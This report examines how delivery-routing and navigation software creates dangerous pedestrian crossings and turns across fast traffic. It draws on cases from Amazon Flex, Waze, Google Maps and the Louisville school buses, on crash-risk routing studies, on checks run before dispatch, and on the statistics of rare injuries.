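The software should therefore penalise both crossings on foot and dangerous U-turns in the same objective. If it adds 300 seconds for each crossing on foot and nothing for a dangerous U-turn, it will choose a legal U-turn whenever that takes less time than the crossing plus the 300-second penalty. With a penalty on both, it might send the van round the block or assign the stops on the far side to another driver.

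#### The quota stays the same

If a driver has ten stops like the one in the example, turning round at each adds 11 minutes to the shift, enough time to deliver about seven packages at the pace drivers described to Vice. Unless the company removes that many packages from the route or extends the shift, the driver still has a reason to cross on foot.

Drivers who change their own routes face the same problem. Amazon Flex still expects British drivers who regroup their stops to deliver every package they started with, so a driver who splits a dangerous stop has to find the extra time.

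The planned times also need to change with the route. If the new stops keep service times based on the old grouped stop, the schedule will allow too little time, even for the same number of packages. A company could test for this by comparing planned and actual times on the changed routes and checking whether drivers still park once to serve both sides.

### Removing the crossing or warning the driver

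Safety specialists rank protections by how much they depend on people behaving correctly. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health lists five levels in this hierarchy of controls, from most to least effective: eliminating the hazard, replacing it with something safer, adding engineering controls, changing how people work, and using protective equipment.

When a driver has parcels for both sides of a highway, making a separate stop on each side eliminates the crossing on foot. Sending the driver to a signalised crossing replaces a dangerous crossing with a safer one. A refuge island is an engineering control, but a road agency has to build it, and a delivery company can only take it into account when planning routes. Training, extra time and phone alerts change how people work. A reflective vest is protective equipment that can help motorists see the driver, but it does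 not lengthen gaps in traffic.

Amazon's recent alerts belong to the fourth level. Amazon Flex's *Safety cues help keep you safe while delivering* (2026) describes warnings that the Flex app shows freelance drivers before they start a block of deliveries. The warnings cover school zones, unpaved roads, railway crossings, risky intersections, bike lanes, weigh stations, places with low clearance, and intersections where only one of the two roads has stop signs. None is specifically about crossing a fast road on foot.

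Such an alert can help when a driver has a choice. A driver who knows about a low bridge can take another road, and one who expects a school zone can slow down. But a driver warned about a grouped stop on a highway would still have packages to deliver on both sides. To avoid the crossing, the driver would have to split the stop and turn the vehicle round, which takes time that the plan may not include.

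A driver who reads a list of hazards before setting off may have forgotten it by the fortieth stop. An alert on arrival would be easier to act on, though drivers may learn to dismiss it if it appears too often. Amazon Flex tells drivers that conditions may differ from the map and that they should use their best judgment, so a road without an alert may still be dangerous.

The information behind the alerts could be more useful during route planning, because software that can identify a risky intersection before the driver leaves could penalize routes that use it or avoid it altogether. Amazon's description of the alerts covers only what drivers see, so it is unclear whether the data also affect the routes.

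Alerts are still useful when the software cannot remove a hazard or has no data about it. Roadworks can close a crossing after the company has planned the route, and drivers may notice that a road marked as quiet on the map is dangerous. Amazon Flex drivers can report navigation problems through the app, and the company says it will message them when the problem is resolved. A report about a dangerous crossing would help most if the company then split the stop for every later driver.

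## Routes that make vehicles turn across fast traffic

Splitting a grouped stop can make a driver turn across the road instead of walking across it. Navigation apps also send private motorists through such turns.

A turning vehicle and a person on foot both need a gap in traffic, but a collision during a turn can injure more people. An oncoming car may hit the side of a turning van, and a van driver looking for a gap may not see a pedestrian in the street the van is entering. If there is no turning lane, a van waiting on a main road to turn left also blocks its lane, and a driver behind may run into it or swerve.

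Where people drive on the right, turning left out of a side street is harder still. The driver has to cross the traffic coming from the left and join the traffic coming from the right. Unless there is a median to wait in, both streams must be clear at the same time.

### How a few seconds favour a junction without a signal

The formula for a pedestrian's average wait also works for a vehicle if it uses the gap that the vehicle needs. In this hypothetical example, a side street meets a main road at a junction without a signal, and the next junction, one block away, has a signal. Using the junction with the signal adds 20 seconds of driving and an average wait of 25 seconds, or 45 seconds in total. The table gives the average wait at the junction without a signal.

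| Gap the driver needs | 500 vehicles an hour | 1,400 vehicles an hour | 1,800 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 3 seconds | 18 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 7.5 seconds | 6 seconds | 37 seconds | 76 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 9 seconds | 74 seconds | 169 seconds |

When traffic is 1,400 vehicles an hour, a driver who needs a 7.5-second gap to turn saves about eight seconds by avoiding the signal. Software that minimizes only travel time will therefore send every such driver through the uncontrolled junction. If 200 drivers a day follow that route, their turns across fast traffic save about 25 minutes in total.

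A loaded van that accelerates slowly might need a nine-second gap. It would wait 74 seconds on average, so the signal would be quicker. An app that uses car drivers' times would still send the van to the uncontrolled junction.

As with crossings on foot, the turn looks quicker when the times are measured from people who take risks. Drivers who accept a six-second gap wait only 18 seconds. In *'Avoid turn' feature*, a discussion on the user forum of the navigation app Waze, one user also points out that people who know a bad left turn avoid it at busy times, so the app receives little data from the hours when the turn is hardest.

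### Adding a cost for the turn

On an ordinary road graph, a junction is a single point, so a left turn adds no more to the route's total weight than driving straight on. *A Two-Stage Solution Approach for the Directed Rural Postman Problem* (Cerrone, Dussault and colleagues, 2018) uses a conversion similar to Irnich and Drexl's, in which each movement from one street to the next becomes a link with its own weight.

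In one set of tests, Cerrone and colleagues gave going straight no penalty, a right turn a penalty of one unit, a left turn two and a U-turn three. They explain that people consider left turns more dangerous than right turns in countries that drive on the right, but they did not derive the penalties from crash data.

Their tests also show why turn costs should enter the calculation early. They compared tours planned using all the costs at once with tours planned by choosing the streets first and arranging the turns afterwards. The streets chosen in the first step made some bad turns unavoidable. In the scenario with the largest gap, the two-step tours were 7.8% shorter, but their turn costs were 56% higher and their total cost was 9.9% higher.

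UPS is often cited as a company that avoids turns across traffic. The Waze forum user asks for a penalty on left turns like the one UPS and FedEx supposedly use, but gives no source, so the comment isn't good evidence of what UPS's rule is, whether it still applies or whether it has prevented any crashes. UPS told Vice that it delivers to one side of the street and then the other, which could reduce left turns between stops, but the van still has to turn round at the end of the delivery area.

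### Waze's option to avoid difficult intersections

In June 2016, Waze introduced an option in Los Angeles to avoid "difficult intersections". LAist's *Waze will finally stop telling you to make those awful left turns* (2016) called unprotected left turns onto busy streets probably the most common complaint about the app among users there. According to The Next Web's *Waze now helps reroute your drive to avoid pain in the ass* (2016), the option also covered large roundabouts and turns with poor visibility.

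Waze identified the junctions with help from its map editors and the city of Los Angeles. The city's chief technology officer told Gizmodo that Los Angeles had supplied the locations of its intersections with traffic signals. The app could then direct drivers to the nearest signal or, as Gizmodo Australia reported, through a series of right turns.

Korosec (2016) reported in *Google's Waze Is Helping Drivers Avoid Left-Hand Turns* that Waze switched the option on automatically for drivers in Los Angeles. The option penalized difficult intersections rather than banning them, since Waze said it might still send drivers through one if the alternative was much longer.

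In May 2016, Waze's difficult-turn setting applied at all hours and gave every marked turn the same penalty, according to *Timed difficult turns*, a draft by Subs5 for the wiki that Waze's map editors use. A fixed penalty can still give different routes at different times if the app knows how long drivers wait. In the example, a driver who needs a 7.5-second gap saves eight seconds by avoiding the signal when 1,400 vehicles pass an hour, and 39 seconds when 500 do. A 20-second penalty would therefore send the driver to the signal in heavy traffic but not in light traffic, which can still be fast enough to kill somebody.

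Subs5 also warns editors against marking every left turn along a road. Giving them all the same penalty doesn't steer the app toward the safest one, and may make it send drivers a long way round to avoid them all.

The option is least useful where there are few other roads. In *Difficult Turn use on Maui*, editors discuss marking left turns onto a main road in Hawaii. One is reluctant to mark too many because the island often lacks good alternatives, and another expects the app to send drivers through a marked turn anyway where the alternative is bad. When the option reached Australia, an editor noted in *Difficult turns* that it also could not handle a quick left-right across several lanes, because editors could mark only single turns.

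Waze's help page *Avoid difficult intersections* still describes an option that drivers can set to "Always" or "Never". Evidence that the option prevents crashes is hard to find. The head of the city's transport department predicted at the launch that it would guide people to safer routes, but the launch reports give no crash figures.

#### Traffic on residential streets

A series of right turns can take drivers round a block of houses, which could add to the traffic on residential streets. Residents of Sherman Oaks, a Los Angeles neighbourhood, told WGBH (2016) that Waze had caused a new morning rush on their streets. One had to move his car out of his garage by 6 a.m. The residents were complaining about Waze's efforts to avoid congestion, not about the new option.

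The detour may be safer for the driver, but it exposes children and other pedestrians to more cars. An app that estimates only its own user's danger leaves out this added risk. It would need to estimate the danger to everyone along the route and update the estimate as its own advice changes the traffic.

### Railway crossings after the Oxnard crash

Some drivers turn in the wrong place even when the planned route is safe. Before dawn on 24 February 2015, a driver following Google Maps in Oxnard, California, turned his truck onto a railway line near a level crossing. A commuter train hit the truck, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recorded one death and 33 injuries.

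In December 2016 the agency recommended that 14 companies and organisations, including Google, Apple, UPS and the mapping group OpenStreetMap US, add data about level crossings to their navigation products. They could use the Federal Railroad Administration's database of about 200,000 crossings. According to AppleInsider, the agency argued that the Oxnard driver would have been less likely to make the mistake if Google Maps had included such data, and perhaps a warning.

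Unlike a turn penalty, a warning does not change the route. A penalty on level crossings could send drivers over a bridge instead, but it would not help those who mistake the tracks for the next street. Fortune (2015) reported speculation that drivers turn onto tracks because they misjudge the distances that navigation devices announce.

The companies were slow to act. In 2015, before the NTSB's formal recommendation, Google agreed to add level-crossing data but gave no timeline. In August 2019, Engadget's *Navigation apps still lack railroad safety info the NTSB requested* reported that only Garmin and TomTom had complied. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) noted that the recommendation was not legally binding, and that Google worried that too many warnings would lead drivers to ignore important ones. UPS said its own navigation system included level crossings, according to The Map Room's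 *Tech Companies Ignore NTSB Request to Add Railway Crossings to Their Maps*.

In September 2019 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2019) wrote to the other 12 recipients to ask what they had done. In March 2023 the NTSB (2023) was still corresponding with OpenStreetMap US about the recommendation. These records show who had the data and when, but not whether warnings have reduced the number of drivers who turn onto tracks. The NTSB's view of the Oxnard crash is a judgement about a single case.

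### Routing by estimated crash risk

A list of bad turns or level crossings covers only known hazards. Crash-risk routing instead gives every road and junction an estimate of danger and includes it in the comparison of routes:

expected crashes = sum of (crash rate per mile × miles) + sum of crash risks at junctions

route cost = travel time + λ × expected crashes

λ is the most travel time, in seconds, that the software will add to a route to avoid one expected crash. When λ is zero, the software finds the quickest route. Raising λ in steps and plotting each new route's travel time against its crash risk gives a trade-off curve.

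This method can miss useful compromises. Suppose three routes take 10, 16 and 20 minutes, with risk scores of 10, 6 and 1. No value of λ makes the method choose the 16-minute route. A planner can find it by setting a limit of 16 minutes and choosing the lowest-risk route within that limit.

#### Blood deliveries in Miami

In *A Two-Phase Safe Vehicle Routing and Scheduling Problem*, Omidvar, Ozguven and colleagues (2017) tested a model on one vehicle carrying blood from a Miami hospital to three others. They sorted Florida's crash records for 2010 to 2012 by road, direction and hour, then divided each crash count by the length of the road and the number of hours to get what they call a crash probability.

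The model's first phase chooses the roads and the order of the hospitals. It minimises the sum of the crash risk and a congestion index, which is travel time divided by the time the same trip would take on an empty road. The second phase keeps the roads but adjusts departure times and speeds.

Omidvar and colleagues report that the combined objective added up to 5.6% to the distance and up to 31% to the travel time. The 31% is too low because they divided the longest delay, 19 minutes on a trip starting at 10 p.m., by the quickest time at 5 p.m., 61 minutes. The quickest trip at 10 p.m. took about 44 minutes, so the delay added 43%.

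Much of the extra time may not have improved safety, because the congestion index can favour a slow road over a fast one. Between 3 and 6 p.m., the quickest route ranked first on the combined objective, although another had a lower estimated crash risk.

The risk estimates also have a weakness, because Omidvar and colleagues did not divide the crash counts by the number of vehicles. If one road has twice as many crashes as another and twice as much traffic, each driver faces the same risk on both, but the model assigns the busier road twice the risk.

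#### Lorry routes in Brazil

In *Planning routes in road freight minimizing logistical costs and accident risks*, Bilato, Rocco and de Azevedo (2022) planned routes for three lorries delivering from Limeira, Brazil, to nine other cities. They started with a national accident probability and adjusted it for each road's type and heavy-vehicle flow. They then used insurance data to simulate a million trips on each link between cities, and took the average accident cost to the haulier as the link's risk cost.

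The software minimised a weighted sum of this risk cost and the cost of fuel and tolls. Changing the weight produced four main plans, with costs in reais:

| Weight on risk | Fuel and tolls | Risk cost | Reduction in risk cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 | 3,832 | None |
| 0.15 | 834 | 3,175 | 17% |
| 0.20 to 0.75 | 851 | 3,106 | 19% |
| 0.80 or more | 966 | 3,071 | 20% |

Bilato and colleagues put the reduction at up to about 18%. The first increase in the weight cuts the risk cost most for the money spent. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.15 adds 105 reais for fuel and tolls and cuts the risk cost by 657, while raising it from 0.75 to 0.80 adds 115 reais and cuts the risk cost by only 36.

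But the study's "risk cost" is only the part of the damaged load's value that the haulier has to pay itself, which the study sets at 1%. It doesn't include injuries, so a crash that killed a pedestrian but left the cargo intact would have a risk cost of zero.

The study's figures also look too high. It gives lorries a 1.91% chance of an accident per trip on the road between Piracicaba and Santa Bárbara. It counts 6,943 heavy vehicles there, apparently per day, which would mean about 130 lorry accidents a day. The trip's risk cost of 789 reais implies an average accident costs the haulier about 41,000 reais, but under the 1% rule, 98% of the accidents in the insurance data would cost the haulier 10,000 reais or less.

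This matters because the software compares the risk cost directly with fuel and tolls. If the true risk costs were a tenth of the published ones, the plan with a weight of 0.15 would cost 105 reais and save 66. The study still clearly illustrates how a trade-off curve works, but it is weak evidence that safer routes save at least as much as they cost.

The reductions in both studies are also predictions, based on comparing routes by the models' own risk scores. Neither study counted crashes among drivers who followed the new routes.

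### When the safer road makes the riskier trip

A route on roads with fewer crashes per mile can still be more dangerous if it is longer. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and several universities, gives average crash rates for different types of road in California and Virginia. The next table applies these rates to a hypothetical trip that a driver can make on either five miles of arterial road (a main road through a built-up area) or eight miles of freeway.

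| State and route | Crashes per million miles | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| California, 5 miles of arterial road | 7.03 | 35 |
| California, 8 miles of freeway | 5.07 | 41 |
| Virginia, 5 miles of arterial road | 8.14 | 41 |
| Virginia, 8 miles of freeway | 2.11 | 17 |

In California, the freeway trip is 15% riskier than the alternative, even though the freeway's crash rate per mile is 28% lower. In Virginia, the freeway trip is less than half as risky as the alternative. A planner who used one state's figures in the other would therefore choose the riskier route.

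The comparison covers crashes of any severity, so it does not show which trip is more likely to kill someone. A left turn on a particular arterial road can also be more dangerous than the state average, so the formula counts junctions separately.

Both earlier studies can leave out the added risk of a longer trip. As Omidvar and colleagues describe their calculation, they divide crashes by road length but do not multiply by length again when they add up a route. Bilato and colleagues average the danger along each link instead of adding it up. They give the trips from Limeira to Mogi Mirim, Limeira to Piracicaba and Piracicaba to Mogi Mirim the same accident probability, 0.147%, although the distances differ.

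#### Too few crashes to rank roads

Many roads also have too few crashes to be ranked by crash counts. In the data that Li and colleagues used, 48,072 stretches of local road in California had 201,656 crashes in ten years, or about 0.42 a year each. If crashes happen at random, an average stretch has a 28% chance of having none in three years. Software that relied on three years of records could rate that stretch as perfectly safe and an identical one with three crashes as especially dangerous.

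Sorting the crashes by hour, as the Miami study did, makes the counts even smaller. Planners can combine each road's record with the average for similar roads, but this hides some of the differences they want to find. They can also measure something that happens more often than crashes.

### Hard braking as a sign of crash risk

Google uses hard braking as an indicator of crash risk. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) defines hard braking as slowing by more than three metres per second every second. In California and Virginia, 18 times as many stretches of road had recorded hard braking as had reported crashes.

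A phone can detect braking from its movement, but dropping the phone can look like braking too. Dicker (2021), in *A smoother ride and a more detailed Map thanks to AI*, explains that Google trained its software on phone data and more accurate data from trips with Google Maps on the car's display. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) describes a machine-learning model for detecting hard braking with phones and reports a strong correlation between the braking it detects and crashes.

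Li and colleagues compared hard braking in September 2025 with ten years of police-reported crashes. Their statistical model accounted for traffic volume, road type, number of lanes, ramps and other features. In both states, roads with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile.

The relationship between hard braking and crashes was about ten times as strong in Virginia as in California. If the researchers used natural logarithms, roads with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia, but only 1.4% more in California. Roads with a ramp had about 70% more crashes in Virginia and almost three and a half times as many in California. Hard-braking data may therefore add little in California to what a map already shows.

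Google presents hard braking as a leading indicator, meaning it gives warning before crashes accumulate. The study does not test this directly, because the braking data come from the end of the period, after nearly all the crashes had happened. Li and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say it limits the findings to things that change slowly, such as road layout. A direct test would use braking in one year to predict crashes in the next.

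The researchers' main example is a freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area that had more than 80 crashes in ten years. Hard braking there was about 70 times the average for California freeways. But the researchers appear to have chosen the merge for its high crash rate, so it does not show how often hard braking would mislead a planner elsewhere.

#### What route choice does with it

Google announced in 2021 that Maps would use hard braking to choose between routes. The app identifies which of the fastest routes has the least expected hard braking and recommends it if the arrival time is the same or the difference is minimal. Google did not say how many seconds count as minimal.

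This rule avoids the objection that safer routes take too long, but it limits the benefit. If a much safer route takes five minutes longer, the app will presumably not recommend it. In the example of the two junctions, turning at the signal takes eight seconds longer than the uncontrolled turn, so the app might recommend it if drivers brake less on the way there.

However, relying on hard-braking data could also lead software to favor turns across fast traffic. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) reports a strong correlation between hard braking and rear-end crashes at eight junctions with signals, where drivers brake when the light changes or a queue forms. At a stop sign on a side street, a driver may wait calmly and then pull out in front of a fast car. Software that counted only hard braking could prefer the stop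 sign and expose the driver to a collision from the side. This is an inference, and Google has not reported that it happens, but it is a reason to give turns across traffic a separate penalty.

Google also estimated in 2021 that the change could eliminate 100 million hard-braking events a year, but this projection does not translate into a number of crashes prevented. Li and colleagues found their association by comparing roads, and moving a driver from one road to another may not reduce that driver's risk by the difference between the roads' averages. Omidvar and colleagues raise a related problem: if most vehicles follow a safe-routing system's advice, the danger may move to other roads along with the traffic.

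Road agencies could use the same data to make a junction safer for everyone, for example by adding a signal or a turning lane. Arora and Li said in January 2026 that Google was preparing to offer the data to road agencies. Trafficure, a traffic-data vendor, reports in its *RMI · Changelog* (2026) that Google released an experimental version in May, along with hourly vehicle counts for individual stretches of road. Those counts could also help a delivery planner estimate how long a van will wait to turn.

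## Finding unsafe routes before and after release

Software with a rule against dangerous crossings can still plan routes that include them if the map is wrong or the rule takes effect too late. A company can check finished routes for these crossings before any driver sets off, and afterwards look for them in reports and records from the road.

### A check before dispatch

A separate program can check every grouped stop in five steps:

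1. Reconstruct the walk. The program draws the driver's path from the planned parking place to each door and back to the van, with extra trips if one person cannot carry all the parcels.
2. Match the path to the roads. Wherever the path crosses a road, the program looks up the speed limit, the number of lanes and any traffic signal.
3. Count the crossings away from signals on each type of road.
4. Flag every stop that exceeds a limit, such as no crossings away from signals on roads above 35 mph.
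5. Plan the flagged stops again, then repeat the check.

In the worked example, with three addresses on each side of a 50 mph road, the program would count six crossings and flag the stop. Splitting the stop reduces the count to zero. The van then has to turn round, so the repeated check should also look for turns across fast traffic.

The reconstructed walk is partly a guess, since drivers can visit the doors in any order. But if even one address is across the road from the van, the driver has to cross at least twice, whatever the order. So a company that allows no crossings of fast roads only has to check whether every address in the group is on the van's side.

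The same program can test new planning software before release. The company can plan last month's deliveries with both the old and new versions and compare the number of flagged stops. If an update saves two minutes per route but doubles the number of flagged stops, the company will know before any driver follows the new routes.

#### Errors that the planner and the check share

If the map lists a 50 mph highway as 25 mph, the planner may group addresses on both sides of it into one stop. A check that uses the same map will then approve the stop.

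Suppose the map gives too low a speed for two in every 100 fast roads. A check with the same map misses dangerous stops on all of those roads. A check with a separately compiled map, also wrong for two roads in 100, misses dangerous stops only on the roads that both maps get wrong. If the errors are independent, that is four roads in 10,000. But the errors may not be independent, because two mapping companies can copy the same out-of-date government file.

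The company's vans provide another source. If they regularly drive at 45 mph along a road that the map lists at 25, the map is probably wrong. When two sources disagree, the check can use the higher speed until somebody finds out which is correct.

Engineers can also test the check by adding invented stops across highways they know to be fast. If any of these pass the check, real stops like them probably will too.

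### A language model as the inspector

In *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes*, Bhattacharya and Kumar (2025) tried using language models that can interpret images to inspect maps of planned routes, leg by leg. Quick commerce is the rapid delivery of groceries and other small orders.

They generated 400 routes in the Indian city of Bengaluru from OpenStreetMap data, and used OR-Tools to choose the order of the stops. For each leg, the models answered four questions:

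- Does the route cross a body of water?
- Does it pass through a railway crossing or over a railway line?
- Does it pass through a pedestrian area?
- Does it pass through a park or forest?

The questions came from a survey of twenty delivery riders in and around Bengaluru and cover only some of the problems the riders described. None is about crossing a busy road. The driving directions that the models inspected also leave out the walk from the vehicle to the door.

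The researchers compared the models' answers with human annotators' labels for the same images. The best open model, gemma3, was right in 79% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 86%. The other five models scored between 34% and 62%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

To judge how useful such a check would be, a company needs to know what share of real problems the model finds and what share of sound routes it wrongly flags, as well as its overall accuracy. For gemma3, these shares were 70% and 22%. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1% of sound routes, but the study gives two figures for the share of problems it found, 78% and 90%, under two names for the same measure. The 78% fits the other results better, because a model that found 90% of the problems and approved 99% of the sound routes would have an overall accuracy of at least 90%, not the reported 86%.

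Most of the cases in the study appear to have had a problem, whereas dangerous stops in a real fleet may be rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 grouped stops are dangerous, and the models do as well on these as they did in the study:

| Model | Dangerous stops found | Dangerous stops missed | Safe stops wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma3 | 70 | 30 | 2,178 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 22 | 99 |

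With gemma3, dispatchers would have to look through more than 30 false alarms for each dangerous stop they found.

Another limitation of the study is that the routes and the images both came from OpenStreetMap, and the annotators judged only the images. If the map left out a railway line, the planner, the model and the annotators could all miss it. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the models read a map, not how well they detect danger on the ground.

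An ordinary program is probably better than a language model at checking routes for busy roads. Speed limits and lane counts are already numbers in the map data, so software can compare them with a limit without interpreting a picture. Some of the smaller models also had trouble distinguishing a route that runs beside a feature from one that crosses it. One wrongly flagged a route as crossing a railway line that only ran close to it, and a similar mistake with a highway would produce many false alarms. A language model may be more useful for information that has no field in the map data, such as a driver's written complaint or an aerial photograph of a road with no sidewalk.

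### The Louisville school buses

Jefferson County Public Schools, the school district of Louisville, Kentucky, introduced new bus routes in August 2023 with little time to test them. AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company, had planned the routes to cope with a shortage of drivers. On the first day, 68% of the morning bus arrivals that GPS recorded were after the school bell. The district then cancelled six days of classes.

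The delays received most of the attention, but the district's audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program* (2024), also documented unsafe stops. It reports that "in a number of cases" pupils had to cross multilane roads without a crosswalk or walk through commercial areas with incomplete sidewalks. Two pupils had to cross Bardstown Road, a large road with no crosswalk there, to reach a stop near a parking lot entrance. Another pupil had to cross a 35 mph road with no crosswalks to reach a stop in a different neighbourhood.

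The audit illustrates the problem but doesn't count every unsafe crossing. Its closest figure to a total is an estimate that the district had to add about 200 stops because the plan had not used "right-side only" stops, where pupils board from their own side of the road, wherever they were necessary. The added stops equal about 0.6% of the 33,363 in the original plan. The estimate doesn't cover every pupil who had to cross a road on the way to a stop.

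The audit provides stronger evidence of planned crossings than exists for Amazon's grouped stops, because the auditors could examine the routes and name the roads. But it concerns children walking to a bus and does not show why the software chose those stops.

AlphaRoute disputes much of the audit. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) describes a 16-page response in which the company rejects the auditors' timeline and their finding that it overlooked almost all the pupils at two schools. AlphaRoute also accuses Prismatic of a conflict of interest, because Prismatic advises school districts on bus routes too. Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, denies this and stands by the findings. The objections in the article do not concern the unsafe stops. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), the district's managers accepted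 nearly all the recommendations, although they objected to how the lead auditor presented them.

#### Missed chances to test

JCPS had several chances to find the unsafe stops before August 2023. In March 2022 it planned to try new start times and routes at a few schools that August, but it then dropped the trial and chose to introduce all the changes at once a year later. During the trial, parents and drivers could have reported bad stops while there were still few enough to fix by hand, although it would not have tested the whole network.

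In January 2023, AlphaRoute sent the district a plan for about 570 buses and mentioned that it involved "longer walking distances". Prismatic found that the district was not told how many pupils would walk further or whether the distances were acceptable. The update listed school start times and showed how many buses would be on the road during the day, so reviewers could see the saving in buses but not which roads pupils would have to cross.

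The district had expected to review most of the routes in March. It received a first version on 10 July and the final one around 17 July, 23 days before the start of school. Staff told the auditors they did not have time to check every route. The transport coordinators, who knew the roads, had taken little part in the planning and noticed many problems as soon as they saw the routes.

AlphaRoute says it delivered a finished plan in May and the district asked for a new one in June, with new data. Prieto says the May files were incomplete, and that AlphaRoute shared them so that staff could see where the stops were. Either way, the district had some stop locations in May and could have started checking them for dangerous crossings. It would have had to repeat the check in July, because in the meantime it sent AlphaRoute stop changes for about 17,000 pupils. An automatic count of crossings would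 have been much easier to repeat than a review by hand.

There were also warnings from elsewhere. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) report that AlphaRoute's routes had caused similar problems in two Ohio cities the year before. The president of the bus drivers' union told Louisville Public Media (2023) that drivers had warned the district about the new routes before school started. These warnings seem to have been mainly about delays, so acting on them might not have removed the unsafe stops.

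#### What a test drive revealed

*We tried to drive a JCPS bus route. Here’s how it went* (Clark and Hicks, 2023) describes two reporters' attempt to drive a randomly chosen route while schools were closed. They finished the morning run 30 minutes late, even with no children on board. In the afternoon they followed a bus driver who was practising the route and had changed the order of the stops. Her order seemed to give her better places to turn round and to spare pupils from crossing busy four-lane streets, but she sometimes reached stops 15 to 20 minutes earlier or later than planned.

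The reporters watched only one driver on one afternoon and inferred her reasons from what they saw. But a test drive can show both that a route is too slow and that drivers have a safer way to complete it. A planner who looked only at the timetable would have counted her changes as errors.

The district later planned to leave more time for such tests. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the district would stop planning routes for three weeks at the end of each summer, and that a team familiar with local roads would design them.

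Changes made after a complaint need the same check as the original route. In a later case, the Louisville television station WDRB reported that a family had objected to a pupil's walk along a busy road. The district moved the stop to the other side, so the pupil had to cross the road as well.

### Signals after release

A check before dispatch cannot find everything, so the company also needs information from the road. Each source misses something:

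| Signal | What it can reveal | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reports | The exact place and the reason it is dangerous | Drivers may not have time to report, or may fear the consequences |
| Overrides and regrouped stops | Places where many drivers reject the plan | Drivers also change routes for parking or convenience |
| Vehicle cameras | New signs, closed roads and some near misses | A camera records only what is in view |
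| Near misses | Danger before anyone is hurt | Nobody may record a near miss on foot |
| Injury claims | Serious harm | Claims are rare and arrive too late for the injured driver |

#### Map feedback and Fleet Edge

Amazon's *It's now easier to navigate deliveries* (2022) explains that freelance Flex drivers can report a map error by tapping a flag on the map, marking the place and describing the change needed.

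A form for reporting map errors could help correct a wrong speed limit, but grouping stops across a highway may be dangerous even when the map is right. The form might not suit a complaint about that danger, and a reviewer could close the complaint after confirming that the map was accurate. A separate button for dangerous crossings would keep reviewers from treating these complaints as map errors.

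Amazon's Fleet Edge system collects map corrections without waiting for drivers to report them. Amazon says vans in its contracted delivery network carry a street-view camera, a GPS receiver and a computer that detect new roads, signs and closures. According to the company, such changes could previously take several weeks to reach its routing software, and Fleet Edge captures them the same day. It also says the system added more than 33,000 signs to its maps in a few months. Amazon gives no figures for crossings on foot.

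If the new signs include speed limits, Fleet Edge could help the planner recognise fast roads. It could also be the independent source that a check before dispatch needs, if the check receives the camera's reading before it is added to the planner's map. Once the check and the planner use the same updated map, both will have the same error whenever the system misreads a sign.

#### Regrouped stops

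Amazon Flex drivers can change a group of addresses with the "Edit stop" function. According to Amazon Flex, a driver chooses an address from the list and taps "Update", and the itinerary changes to match. The app also shows a pin for every address as the driver approaches a grouped stop, so the driver may see that some houses are across the road before choosing where to park.

If many drivers split the same grouped stop, the company has a reason to look at it. One split is weak evidence, since Amazon says that drivers frequently deviate from its computed routes for reasons that include parking and traffic. Comparing the stop with similar ones would be more informative. If drivers split 5% of grouped stops on quiet streets and 40% of those that span one particular highway, parking preferences alone probably would not explain the difference. The app could also ask drivers for their reason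 with a single tap, with "unsafe crossing" as one of the answers.

Amazon's description of "Edit stop" covers only the driver's own itinerary, so it is unclear whether an edit changes the stop for later drivers.

#### Why drivers may not report or override

Splitting the stop in the worked example adds 66 seconds to a driver's route, and the driver still has the same number of packages to deliver. Amazon Flex says it aims to give drivers routes that they can complete safely within the estimated time. If drivers who split dangerous stops regularly finish late, the estimated time is too short to meet that aim. Drivers may also leave dangerous stops unsplit because they lack time, so an absence of splits does not show that the stops are safe.

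In Louisville, the planned times left little time for safer choices. The district had tentatively suggested allowing 60 seconds per bus stop, but the figure in AlphaRoute's planning notes was 30. Over a morning with 50 stops, the difference removes 25 minutes from the timetable.

Discipline can also discourage drivers from reporting. A driver who reports parking illegally to avoid a crossing, or running across a highway to save time, may be admitting to breaking company rules. Prismatic's auditors found that more of the district's employees than usual feared retaliation for talking to the auditors, and some said that managers had ignored their warnings. The audit covered a school district, so it doesn't show how common such fears are among delivery drivers.

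Low reporting can make the most dangerous depot look the safest. Suppose one depot has 40 dangerous stops and its drivers report half of them. Another has 200, but its drivers fear for their jobs and report only 5%. The company receives 20 reports from the first depot and 10 from the second.

A company can reduce this distortion by adding time to the route when a driver splits a dangerous stop and keeping reports out of performance scores. It can also inspect a random sample of stops at every depot, which does not depend on anyone's willingness to complain.

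### Why few injuries prove little

A company's record of no driver injuries at grouped stops is stronger evidence of safety if its drivers have made many crossings.

Suppose each crossing has the same chance *p* of causing a serious injury, and that crossings are independent. The chance of no injuries in *n* crossings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

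(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 crossings without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require three million injury-free crossings.

To see what this means for a large fleet, take an invented rate of one serious injury per million crossings, and the roughly 85,000 contracted drivers that Vice reported in 2021. If each made ten crossings a day:

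85,000 × 10 = 850,000 crossings a day

850,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.85 injuries a day

That is one serious injury about every 1.2 days, or roughly 310 a year. A depot with 100 drivers would make only 1,000 crossings a day and average one injury in 1,000 days. It would have about a one in three chance of having no injuries in three years of daily deliveries, so its manager could honestly believe that the crossings were safe.

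A year without a recorded injury at that depot would also be weak evidence that its own routes are safe. Such a year covers 365,000 crossings, which puts the upper limit on the injury rate at about eight per million crossings, or eight times the assumed average. If the company recorded only half of all injuries, the limit would double.

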